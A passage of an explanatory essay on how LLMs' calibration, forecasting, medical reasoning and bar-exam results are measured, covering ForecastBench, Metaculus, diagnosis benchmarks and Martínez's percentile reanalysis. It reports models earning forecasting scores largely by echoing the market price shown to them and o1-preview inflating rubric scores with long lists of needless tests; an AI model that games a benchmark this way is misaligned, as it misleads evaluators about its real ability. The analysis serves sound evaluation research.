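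The probabilities an LLM assigns to possible answers could signal how likely it is to be right. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that larger models' probabilities closely matched their accuracy on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. When models proposed an answer and then estimated the probability that it was true, those estimates were informative too. The researchers also trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly before they answered it. This worked well on familiar kinds of questions and partly carried over to new ones, though the predictions were less well calibrated there.

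Later training can weaken this match. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that GPT-4's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions after the first stage of training, but much less closely after later stages. Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blames training that penalises "I don't know" as much as an error. But a mismatch can sometimes be an improvement. A model that says "I don't know" where ordinary text would give a date no longer predicts that text well, and Kalai and colleagues accept that a model trained not to hallucinate should be poorly calibrated in this sense.

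Word probabilities also have a practical flaw, because one answer can take many forms. A model might divide its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "the French capital" and seem unsure when it is not. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues dealt with this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). Their method samples several answers to a question, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the answers are spread:

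semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of the probability in each group, and the sum runs over all groups. If ten sampled answers all give the same year, the entropy is 0. If they split five, three and two over three years, it is about 1.03, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. High entropy suggests that the answer is made up. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, the method's average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a version that ignored meaning. The two-answer check that Kalai and colleagues used in 2026 is a cruder form of the same idea.

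Semantic entropy is calculated from a model's outputs, so it can't show what happens inside the network. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2025), Javier Ferrando and colleagues found patterns of internal activity in Google's Gemma 2 models that distinguished people, films and other entities the model knew from those it did not. By altering this activity, they could make a model refuse questions about a famous person or invent facts about a made-up one. They identified the patterns in a model trained only to predict text, but the same patterns affected refusals in the version trained for conversation. Later training had apparently used an existing signal instead of creating a new one.

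Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model tended by default to decline questions about people, but activity associated with familiar names suppressed this tendency. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model confidently invented facts about an unknown person. As in the Othello experiment, altering the internal state changed the output in the predicted way.

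These results show that LLMs can have an internal signal related to what they know. But the signal Anthropic found tracks whether a name is familiar, not whether a particular answer is true. For example, the model recognised the name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and then credited him with a famous paper he did not write. A signal that works for well-known people may also fail for legal cases or chemical reactions.

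Even when the signal is useful, the model's words may not reflect it. A model could carry good information about its uncertainty and still write "I'm certain" because later training rewarded a confident tone. To check, researchers would have to alter the signal and see whether the model's stated confidence changed with it. Consistency also doesn't reveal an error that the model makes every time. If its training data repeats a popular myth, ten sampled answers may all repeat it, with an entropy of zero. All this leaves open whether such a signal counts as awareness of one's own ignorance, which Quattrociocchi and colleagues could still deny on philosophical grounds.

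### Answers that change between days

Users usually ask a chatbot a question once, so they can't see how much its answers would vary. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has been asking leading chatbots the same questions every day. The project's first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers ten weeks in 2026. Full Fact staff examined the repeated answers to 22 questions, from simple facts to contested matters such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

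Many of the answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But in a few cases the answers were clearly inconsistent over time, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer. A one-day test could have marked such a model right or wrong depending on the date.

A chatbot's answer can change for reasons other than uncertainty. The chatbot may choose its words partly at random, find different web pages when it searches, or run on a new version of the model, and sometimes the facts change. To separate these causes, a tester could ask the same question many times on one day, with search switched off, and compare how much the answers vary within that day with how much they vary between days.

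Full Fact also found that some chatbots presented outdated information as current, and that several described rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Asking again might not reveal these mistakes, because a chatbot could give the same wrong answer every day for ten weeks.

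## Forecasting, where events supply the answers

Full Fact's staff could check the chatbots against answers that someone already knew. When a question is about next month, the tester has to wait to see what happens. The resulting answers cannot contain experts' shared mistakes, and no model can have memorised them in advance.

Judging a forecaster takes many forecasts, though. If someone gives rain a 70% chance and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been good.

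### How ForecastBench works

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test that the Forecasting Research Institute still runs. Each fortnightly round has 250 market questions and 250 dataset questions (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, 2025). The market questions come from sites where people bet on events or forecast them, such as Polymarket and Metaculus. One asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. Programs generate the dataset questions from templates and public statistics. An example is whether the Philippines will have more riots than its recent average.

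The institute finalizes the questions ten days before the forecasts are due, which leaves time to survey people. AI teams receive the questions only 24 hours before the deadline, so they have little time to game the test.

People have taken part once, in July 2024, when 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters (people with a strong record in earlier tournaments) each answered at least 20 questions from a sample of 200. The institute scored the median forecast of each group, so an AI system is compared with a group's combined judgment rather than a typical member's.

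### Why honest probabilities score best

ForecastBench uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). This score is proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but states q. The expected score is

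p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only (q − p)² depends on the stated probability, q, and it is smallest when q = p. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 for stating 70% and a worse score of 0.30 for stating 100%.

Other reasonable-looking rules lack this property. In March 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* introduced the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). A perfect forecaster gets 100, and one who always says 50% gets 50. On a single question, someone who believes 70% can expect 58 points for saying so but 70 for claiming certainty. When a reader asked about this, the institute conceded the error but explained that it does not affect the ranking. The institute averages the squared errors before taking the root, so within each type of question the index ranks forecasters in the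 same order as the average squared error does.

### Calibration and resolution

In 1973, Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score has three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error and resolution are calculated from groups of forecasts with the same stated probability. Calibration error is the measure used for Humanity's Last Exam, without the final square root. Resolution is the squared gap between the share of a group's events that happened and the share of all events that happened, averaged over all forecasts. Uncertainty is the share of all events that happened multiplied by one minus that share, so it is the same for everyone who answers the same questions.

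Imagine ten events, of which five happen. Three forecasters give these probabilities:

| Forecaster | Events 1–5 (four happen) | Events 6–10 (one happens) | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 80% | 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Cleo | 100% | 0% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

Uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for all three. Ben's groups each differ from the overall share by 0.3, so his resolution is 0.3² = 0.09 and his score is 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16. Cleo separates the events just as well but is overconfident. Ana, like model A in the first section, is perfectly calibrated but can't tell likely events from unlikely ones.

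In *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, Merkle and Hartman (2018) caution that this method suits repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain, and that its results are harder to interpret when a tournament mixes questions about riots, inflation and swimming records.

The uncertainty term also makes it misleading to compare raw scores across question sets. If only 5% of the events in a set happen, a forecaster who always says 5% scores 0.0475, about half the 0.096 that the superforecasters scored on ForecastBench. The institute therefore now adjusts for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the squared error of the market's forecast. On dataset questions, it estimates difficulty from how well other forecasters did.

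### From a clear human lead to near parity

In the first results, from 2024, the superforecasters scored 0.096, the public 0.121 and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.122. By October 2025, the adjusted scores were 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, and the public had fallen to 22nd place. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, 2026) reports that the gap was 0.017 in January. xAI's Grok 4.20 and a system from Cassi AI shared second place.

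On 16 July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, so a gap as large as the observed one would be unsurprising if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. In March, the institute had extrapolated that parity would come in spring 2027, with a margin of error that included July 2026.

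Cassi's system also moved ahead of the superforecasters on market questions. In April, the superforecasters led the nearest AI by 80.3 to 75.8 on the Brier Index, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. In August, they trailed Cassi by 75.6 to 76.6, according to Dominus (2026) in *The Copier Line*. Their forecasts had not changed, but their index fell because the institute rescales it as the pool of questions gets harder.

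The human forecasts in this comparison are two years old. GPT-4.5, for example, answered none of the questions the superforecasters had answered, so the institute had to compare the two through other models. It warns that this indirect comparison becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasting services. The first part of its objection is overstated, because Karger and colleagues say that participants could see and discuss one another's forecasts from about halfway through the nine-day exercise.

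Metaculus runs a live contest that avoids the problem of old human forecasts. Ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answer the same questions, and Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts so the bots cannot copy them. Metaculus combines each side's answers into a team forecast. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

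| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the latest difference between the Pros and the bots could easily be chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten Pros still individually beat every bot. In spring, the Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, but when the bots won, it was often by a larger margin.

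In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) wrote in November that AI forecasters now "equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. The results of these two tests fit "equal" better than "beat". Alexander's claim also applies mainly to specialised systems, which search for news and combine many forecasts. Alexander estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind them.

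### How agreement with people can return unseen

On market questions, ForecastBench's tournament gives models the crowd's forecast, or market price, from the day the institute set the questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts, in which crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened. A model that repeats the market price will therefore look well calibrated without doing any forecasting of its own.

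GPT-4.5's forecasts almost matched the prices in its prompts, with a correlation of 0.994. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and half its forecasts were within 0.5 percentage points of the price. Its forecasts were scored against actual events, but it earned its score largely by agreeing with people.

In the 2024 results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.107 on market questions when given the price and 0.133 without it. On dataset questions, it scored 0.138 in both conditions. If a market question had no outcome yet, the institute used the crowd's latest forecast as the answer, so the 2024 scoring also directly rewarded agreement with the crowd.

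Dominus compared later runs in which the institute gave its own models the same questions with and without the price. The typical Brier Index was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9, so the models' changes to it made the forecasts slightly worse.

Dominus also tested 527 entries against the market price and found that 442 did significantly worse. None did significantly better after correction for the number of tests. Dominus describes this as the price the forecasters "were shown", but the calculation uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, which was ten days newer and harder to beat. Even so, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no better than they would have by repeating the older price.

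The superforecasters could also see the market prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. But they beat the market on the 57 market questions that have since resolved, with a Brier score of 0.083 against the market's 0.100. Cassi's system had a larger set of questions and also beat the market on them. Both results are statistically significant if we test only these two, which other people had singled out before Dominus's analysis.

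Two well-informed forecasters will often agree, so a forecast close to the market price doesn't prove copying. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026 preprint) therefore measures how much a forecast improves a statistical prediction that already uses the price. Over 25 rounds, leading models added about 0.001 nats (a unit of information), which means they raised the probability given to the actual outcome by about 0.1%. The superforecasters added about 0.09 nats, or 9%. The human figure comes from a single round, and Vaticinus Research builds forecasting systems itself. Specialised systems with research tools did somewhat better than the standard models, but the evidence for that is fragile.

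Using the market price is sensible for someone who wants the best forecast. When Cassi's system disagrees strongly with the market, an LLM reviews its forecast, and this step improved its Brier score by nearly 0.01. A tester could measure how much a system relies on the price by showing it one that is 20 percentage points too high. A system that only copies the price would raise its forecast by 20 points. A good forecaster would also raise its forecast somewhat, since real prices carry information, but by less when it had strong evidence of its own.

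### Leaked outcomes and too few events

Waiting for events to happen takes time, so developers often run backtests, in which a model forecasts events that have already happened but that its training data should not cover. Karger and colleagues warn that the published end dates of training data are only estimates and that later training can add newer facts. A search tool can also reveal the outcome, for example by finding an old article that someone updated after the event.

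Good Judgment describes a Financial Times backtest designed to prevent leaks. The newspaper compared an AI system with the market and with superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI did about as well as the market and, according to its explanations, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment stresses that in September 2025 the superforecasters were 100% sure of a rate cut, while the market-implied probability was in the low 90s. But a forecast of 92% has a Brier score of only 0.0064 when the event happens, compared with 0 for certainty. The Federal Reserve normally decides on rates eight times a year, so the test covers little more than a dozen decisions.

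ForecastBench has many more questions, but its human comparison on market questions still uses only those 57. Relative to the market, Cassi's advantage is 0.022 and the superforecasters' is 0.017. The 95% confidence interval for each is about 0.034 wide, so the difference between them is very weak evidence that Cassi forecasts better. One superforecaster, quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, also pointed out that with enough AI entries, one will eventually beat the human score by chance.

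Questions may also depend on each other. If n questions fall into groups of m, and results within a group have correlation r, they carry about as much information as this many independent questions:

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If 100 questions come in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, they provide about as much information as 27 independent questions. ForecastBench includes questions about the same statistic's value on up to eight dates, and a single recession could determine the answers to questions about jobs, share prices and inflation.

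### What good forecasting shows about understanding

Forecasting tests an important part of epistemic competence, because a forecaster who is often confidently wrong scores badly. It does not test whether a model can abstain, since the model has to give a probability for every question.

Forecasting skill is weaker evidence of understanding. A table of how often it rains in each month can be as well calibrated as Ana without understanding weather. Resolution is harder to achieve, but a simple statistical model that uses today's air pressure as well as the month can have it too. Many dataset questions suit such models, and the institute says that LLMs may have an advantage on them because they can quickly look up data and past frequencies. Market questions more often concern one-off events, but Good Judgment notes that they have included whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record,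 which a statistical model could also estimate.

Better evidence would be a system that repeatedly improved on both past frequencies and the market price across many unrelated events, because it would have to be finding useful information in the details of each case. Cassi's results hint at this, but Cassi combines search tools with several models, so its performance may not be due to any one LLM.

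Another approach is to ask how events are related. ForecastBench originally included questions about pairs of events, such as a US recession and a record high for the stock market. With these included, GPT-4o scored 0.130 in 2024, worse than the superforecasters' 0.076. But the superforecasters had not answered the paired questions, so the researchers multiplied their separate forecasts as if the events were independent. Current models may do much better, but Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the abilities that researchers still need to test.

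Some mistakes in such forecasts can be detected before the outcome is known. Suppose a model gives the Democrats a 50% chance of winning an election, and gives a stock market crash a 10% chance if they win and a 20% chance if they lose. Its overall chance of a crash should then be 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 20% = 15%. If it gives 25% when asked separately, its forecasts contradict each other, whether or not the market crashes.

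## Diagnosis: correct answers and the cost of mistakes

Doctors, unlike forecasters, often have to act before anyone knows the answer. They usually begin with a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, and then order tests to narrow it down. Two studies from April 2026 seem to conflict on how well LLMs do this.

In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (2026), Rao, Esmail and colleagues gave 21 models 29 written cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case unfolded in stages, from the differential diagnosis through testing to the final diagnosis and treatment. With full information, the models named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, according to TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds*. But their failure rate on the differential diagnosis often exceeded 80%.

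*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) concluded that OpenAI's o1 models outperformed doctors overall. In its most realistic experiment, o1 and two attending physicians listed possible diagnoses for 76 real emergency patients, using the written records available at three points in each visit. Two other physicians scored the lists and could rarely tell which came from a machine. The table shows how often the lists from o1 and each attending physician contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

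| Stage of the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After seeing the emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to hospital | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

### Two ways to score a list

Rao's team failed a differential diagnosis unless it included every condition in the answer key and no incorrect ones. Brodeur's team checked only whether the list covered the condition the patient turned out to have. For example, a woman with sudden chest pain might turn out to have a blood clot in the lung, when the answer key also lists a heart attack, a torn aorta and a collapsed lung. A list that included the clot but omitted the collapsed lung would fail under Rao's rule and pass under Brodeur's.

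| Model's list | Rao's rule | Brodeur's rule |
|---|---|---|
| All four conditions and nothing else | Pass | Pass |
| Heart attack, clot, torn aorta | Fail | Pass |
| All four plus six far-fetched conditions | Fail | Pass |
| Heart attack, torn aorta, collapsed lung | Fail | Fail |

Rao's rule is harder to satisfy when a question has more options. If a question offers eight conditions and a model has an independent 80% chance of judging each one correctly, it will get all eight right only 0.8⁸ = 17% of the time and fail the other 83% of such questions. A final diagnosis is usually a single condition, so the rule affects it much less. TechTarget's statement that the models could not provide "appropriate" differential diagnoses more than 80% of the time is misleading, because a list that lacked one condition also counted as a failure.

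The models did have more trouble with these lists, though. Rao and colleagues also report overall accuracy of 81 to 90%, so this measure evidently gives partial credit. In their regression, accuracy on this measure was about 21 percentage points lower for differential diagnosis than for final diagnosis. That is a real weakness, but much smaller than the headline figures suggest.

They also combined the five stages into a new score, PrIME-LLM, by plotting a model's accuracies on a radar chart and measuring the area inside. Scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.78, a wider spread than for accuracy, which they take as a sign that accuracy obscures important differences. But most of the extra spread arises because area grows with the square of the distances plotted. Squaring accuracies of 0.81 and 0.90, for example, gives 0.66 and 0.81. The two measures also rank the models almost identically, with a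 correlation of 0.98.

The scoring rules are enough to make the two studies compatible, but they may not explain the whole difference. The studies also used different cases, and Rao's team left optional reasoning settings off, which may have held back some models. No doctors answered Rao's questions, so the study can't show whether they would have done better. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this, yet they write that clinicians preserve uncertainty while LLMs "collapse prematurely onto single answers". The failure rate can't establish that LLMs do this, because a model also fails if it lists one condition too many. Researchers could score the same lists both ways to find out how much the rules matter, and give Rao's cases to doctors to see whether they do better than the models.

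### Does listing more earn more?

Another experiment in Brodeur's study tested decisions about how to manage patients in five written cases. The median score was 89% for o1-preview, an early version of o1, and 34% for physicians using conventional resources. A critic writing as allenlimd objects in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that the scoring rubric mostly rewards long lists. One question, about unexplained weight loss, offers 19 points across 22 items. A scan of the abdomen earns one point, as does asking whether the patient can afford food, and needless tests lose no points.

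The critic found a similar problem in an experiment on choosing tests. For a patient with Crohn's disease, o1-preview proposed appointments with four kinds of specialist and more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy. The graders rated this plan "helpful", the second-highest mark.

This is a serious objection to the 89% figure. Under such a rubric, a doctor who orders the five most useful tests will score lower than a model that orders everything, even if the doctor's plan is better for the patient. GPT-4 scored only 42% on the same cases, so LLMs don't automatically score well, but o1-preview may have listed more items than GPT-4 did. A fairer comparison would limit everyone to the same number of items or deduct points for unnecessary ones.

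The objection is weaker for diagnosis. On 101 published cases, o1-preview beat a group of physicians even when only the first diagnosis on each list counted. allenlimd also makes two mistakes. The 67.1% in the emergency experiment counts a correct diagnosis anywhere on the list, not only at the top. The physicians in the management experiment did answer the same five cases as o1-preview, although in an earlier study. Brodeur and colleagues do not appear to have replied publicly.

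The critic is right that o1's lead in the emergency experiment shrank as information accumulated. By the time patients were admitted, o1 was ahead of the better physician by only two patients out of 76. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, because emergency doctors often care more about how urgent a case is and what to do immediately than about naming the disease. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield adds that the study did not analyse which patients the model got wrong. The errors could be spread evenly or concentrated among elderly patients or people with unusual symptoms.

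### When every diagnosis on offer is wrong

A doctor making a differential diagnosis can keep several possibilities open, but a multiple-choice exam allows less doubt because one of the options is always right. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested what 17 models do when the right answer may not be among the options.

The researchers used questions from three medical benchmarks. The most realistic benchmark consists of complex cases from JAMA journals, each with the question "What would you do next?" The researchers first varied the number of wrong options, known as distractors, and accuracy fell as they added more. Some of that drop is inevitable, since a random guess is right half the time with two options and a quarter of the time with four.

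They then replaced the right option with a way to abstain. On the JAMA cases with three distractors, GPT-5.2 chose it at these rates:

| Option in place of the right answer | How often GPT-5.2 chose it |
|---|---|
| "None of the Above" | about 50% |
| "I don't know" | 25% |
| "I need assistance" | 20% |

Random guessing would give 25%. In the remaining cases, GPT-5.2 picked a wrong option. The three distractors were the same each time, so the wording of the alternative clearly mattered. "I don't know" may seem an odd description of a model's position when it has confidently ruled out all three, but it was still a better choice than a next step the model had ruled out.

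In another test, the models could also choose "None of the Above" if they could rule out every option, or "I don't know" if they were unsure. On average, they chose "I don't know" in 5 to 9% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and a wrong option in 52 to 71%. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" less than 1% of the time.

Guo and colleagues also say that merely offering "I don't know" increases wrong answers, but it did so only for some models and settings. For GPT-5.2, wrong answers rose by 3 percentage points on the JAMA cases and fell by 2 on the exam questions. When the model reasoned step by step, they fell by 6 points on the JAMA cases and rose by 7 on the exam questions.

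Guo and colleagues call the gap between a model's accuracy and its abstention rate its "humility deficit", and find that it generally grows with model size. But a tiny model that guesses at random would score 25% on both and have no deficit, so the gap can widen because larger models know more. The abstention rate is more informative. Doctors' scores on the same test would be a useful comparison, especially on the JAMA cases, where the second-best next step may still be reasonable. Guo and colleagues did not measure how close the distractors were to the right answer.

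### Weighting mistakes by their cost

Brodeur's team also measured what share of "cannot-miss" diagnoses, conditions too dangerous to overlook, appeared on the lists. The median for o1-preview was 92%, not significantly higher than for the physicians. That comparison used fewer than 20 responses per group, so it could easily have missed a real difference. Still, this measure shows whether the model avoids the worst mistakes, which an ordinary accuracy score doesn't.

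Suppose that five of 100 patients have an emergency and should go to hospital, and that doctors have correctly identified them. A missed emergency costs 100 units of harm, and a needless referral costs 1. Three systems decide whom to refer:

| System | Emergencies missed | Needless referrals | Agreement with doctors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refers nobody | 5 | 0 | 95% | 500 |
| Refers the five emergencies and five others | 0 | 5 | 95% | 5 |
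| Refers everybody | 0 | 95 | 5% | 95 |

The first two systems have the same agreement score, but one does 100 times as much harm as the other. Referring everybody agrees with the doctors on only five patients, yet it does less than a fifth of the harm of referring nobody. The first system's kappa is 0, meaning it agrees with the doctors no more than would be expected by chance, but kappa doesn't measure how much harm the mistakes do.

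The same costs determine when a referral is worthwhile. Let p be the probability that a patient has an emergency:

expected cost of referring = (1 − p) × cost of a needless referral

expected cost of not referring = p × cost of a missed emergency

Referring is better when the first is smaller than the second, which means when

p > cost of a needless referral / (cost of a needless referral + cost of a missed emergency)

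Here the threshold is 1 / (1 + 100), or about 1%. If a missed emergency were only ten times as bad as a needless referral, the threshold would be about 9%, and if the two mistakes were equally bad, it would be 50%. A doctor who refers a patient with a 3% chance of an emergency may therefore be making a good decision, even though such referrals are needless 97 times in 100.

To use a threshold of 1%, a system has to be well calibrated at very low probabilities. If it estimates the chance of an emergency at 0.5% when the true figure is 2%, it will send home patients it should refer. By the formula used earlier for error-free answers, a tester would have to check about 300 patients whom the system sent home, and find no emergencies among them, to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such patients had one.

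How much harm a mistake does is also open to dispute. A patient may mind a wasted day in hospital more than the doctor does, and a needless referral does more harm when the emergency department is already full. A tester can calculate the total harm using several plausible estimates for each mistake and check whether the same system always comes out best.

Some real systems make both kinds of mistake often. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and overly urgent care in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. Changing the threshold could not fix both problems, because lowering it would catch more emergencies but also produce more needless referrals. The system would have to get better at telling the two groups apart, which in forecasting terms means better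 resolution. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) reports that even strong models both recommend unnecessary care and miss needed care, and that irrelevant changes to a patient's wording can alter the models' advice.

### Grading the severity of harm

A treatment plan can contain a dozen decisions, and mistakes in it can range from trivial to fatal. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark that accounts for how serious each mistake is. Its 100 cases come from real questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford, with details changed to protect patients. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means the doctor should take the action, and 3 or less means the doctor should not. The further a rating is from 5, the more serious it is to get that action wrong.

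Mild, moderate and severe harms have weights of 1, 8 and 24. Suppose a case calls for three actions, one of which prevents severe harm and the other two mild harm. A plan that leaves out one of the actions preventing mild harm covers 25 of the 26 points, or 96%, while a plan that leaves out the one preventing severe harm covers only 2, or 8%. A simple count would give both plans two thirds. The overall score also falls when a plan includes harmful actions, so listing everything is a poor strategy.

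In the current version of the study, systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Tools that search medical sources before answering had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test. Wu and colleagues also scored a plan of doing nothing, which could have led to severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any model they tested.

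These rates describe what might happen if someone followed the model's plan exactly and did nothing else. They probably overstate the danger, because the automated grader often counted an action as missing if the model had only implied it. The cases came mostly from outpatients with puzzling but less urgent problems, so the rates may not apply to emergencies.

The team chose the weights because they kept the ranking of models stable, not as estimates of how much worse one harm is than another. The physicians also rated only medical harm to the patient, leaving out money and strain on the health system. A needless referral that wastes time but does the patient no medical harm would therefore count little against a model, which may be one reason most severe errors are omissions.

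### From the model's answer to the user's decision

A model's good advice helps only if the person receiving it acts on it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant received one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student's sudden, severe headache. They had to name relevant conditions and choose among five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used their usual methods, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

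| Respondent | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with an LLM chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming at least one relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

Part of the drop from 94.9% may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition, which favours longer lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. But list length can't explain the drop in the second column, where everyone chose a single course of action.

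The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73% of the conversations, well below their score when they had the whole scenario. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. Users then often failed to pick out the right suggestion, perhaps because only about a third of the conditions the models mentioned were relevant. Of two users who described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

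All groups also tended to underestimate how urgent their scenario was. The accuracy figures don't reflect how dangerous that is, because calling an ambulance for a cold counts as no worse an error than staying at home with a brain haemorrhage.

Standard tests did not predict these problems. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about conditions for which their users scored below 20%. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with LLMs playing patients, the LLMs did better than the human participants had, and their results were a poor predictor of which scenarios people would find hard.

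*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) attributes this kind of gap to benchmarks that supply a complete written case. Doctors usually have to assemble the case by asking questions. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history matched the final one in 66 cases. A model that answers written cases perfectly may still be poor at finding out what a patient hasn't mentioned.

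The trial with the public took place in 2024, and newer models may ask better questions. A more recent trial by Wu and colleagues gave 101 physicians access to GPT-5.4 for some of the benchmark's cases. Physicians wrote better plans with access than without it, so an LLM can help people who know what to look for. But the assisted physicians scored below leading models working alone. Many barely used the assistant, and those who used it more often left out good recommendations it made. Adding all its recommendations to the physicians' plans would have produced higher scores than either the plans they submitted or the assistant's advice alone.

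## Law: passing the bar exam and inventing citations

Exam scores did not predict how much LLMs would help people with medical problems. The most famous AI result in law also came from an exam. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated version of the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers, and had scored in the top 10% of test-takers.

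### One score, four percentiles

Half the marks on this exam come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from written work. GPT-4 earned 158 out of 200 points on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half, for a total of 298. Most states that use the exam require 270 to pass.

A percentile is the share of some group that scored lower, so it depends on the group. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that the exam has no official percentiles and that OpenAI gave no source for its figure. A score of 300 does reach the 90th percentile on a chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois. But most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. Other groups give lower figures:

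| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written work |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last row follows from the one above it. Of every 100 first-time test-takers, about 62 score below 298, and 31 of those score below 270 and fail. That leaves 69 people who pass, 31 of whom did worse than GPT-4, and 31 / 69 is 45%. (The paper's abstract says 48th, which is its figure for a score of 300.)

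The 15th percentile for written work is the least certain figure. Martínez treats everyone with a written score below 135 as having failed the exam, but some of them must have passed because of good multiple-choice scores. GPT-4 outscored those people, so its true percentile is probably a little higher. But the lawyers who graded GPT-4's essays had no official rubric and no reported training in grading this exam. They compared the essays with good answers from Maryland, but the scores those answers received are unknown. If the lawyers graded GPT-4 nine points too generously, its true score would fall below the 5th percentile of those who passed.

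VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers reject Martínez's conclusion. Martínez does not dispute that GPT-4 passed, because the essay grades would have to be very wrong to bring its score of 298 below the passing score of 270.

The prompt also affected the percentile. Martínez reran the multiple-choice questions and found that GPT-4 got 70.9% right when simply told to answer, and 79.5% with worked examples and a more detailed prompt. Among people who passed, those scores fall at the 48th and 82nd percentiles.

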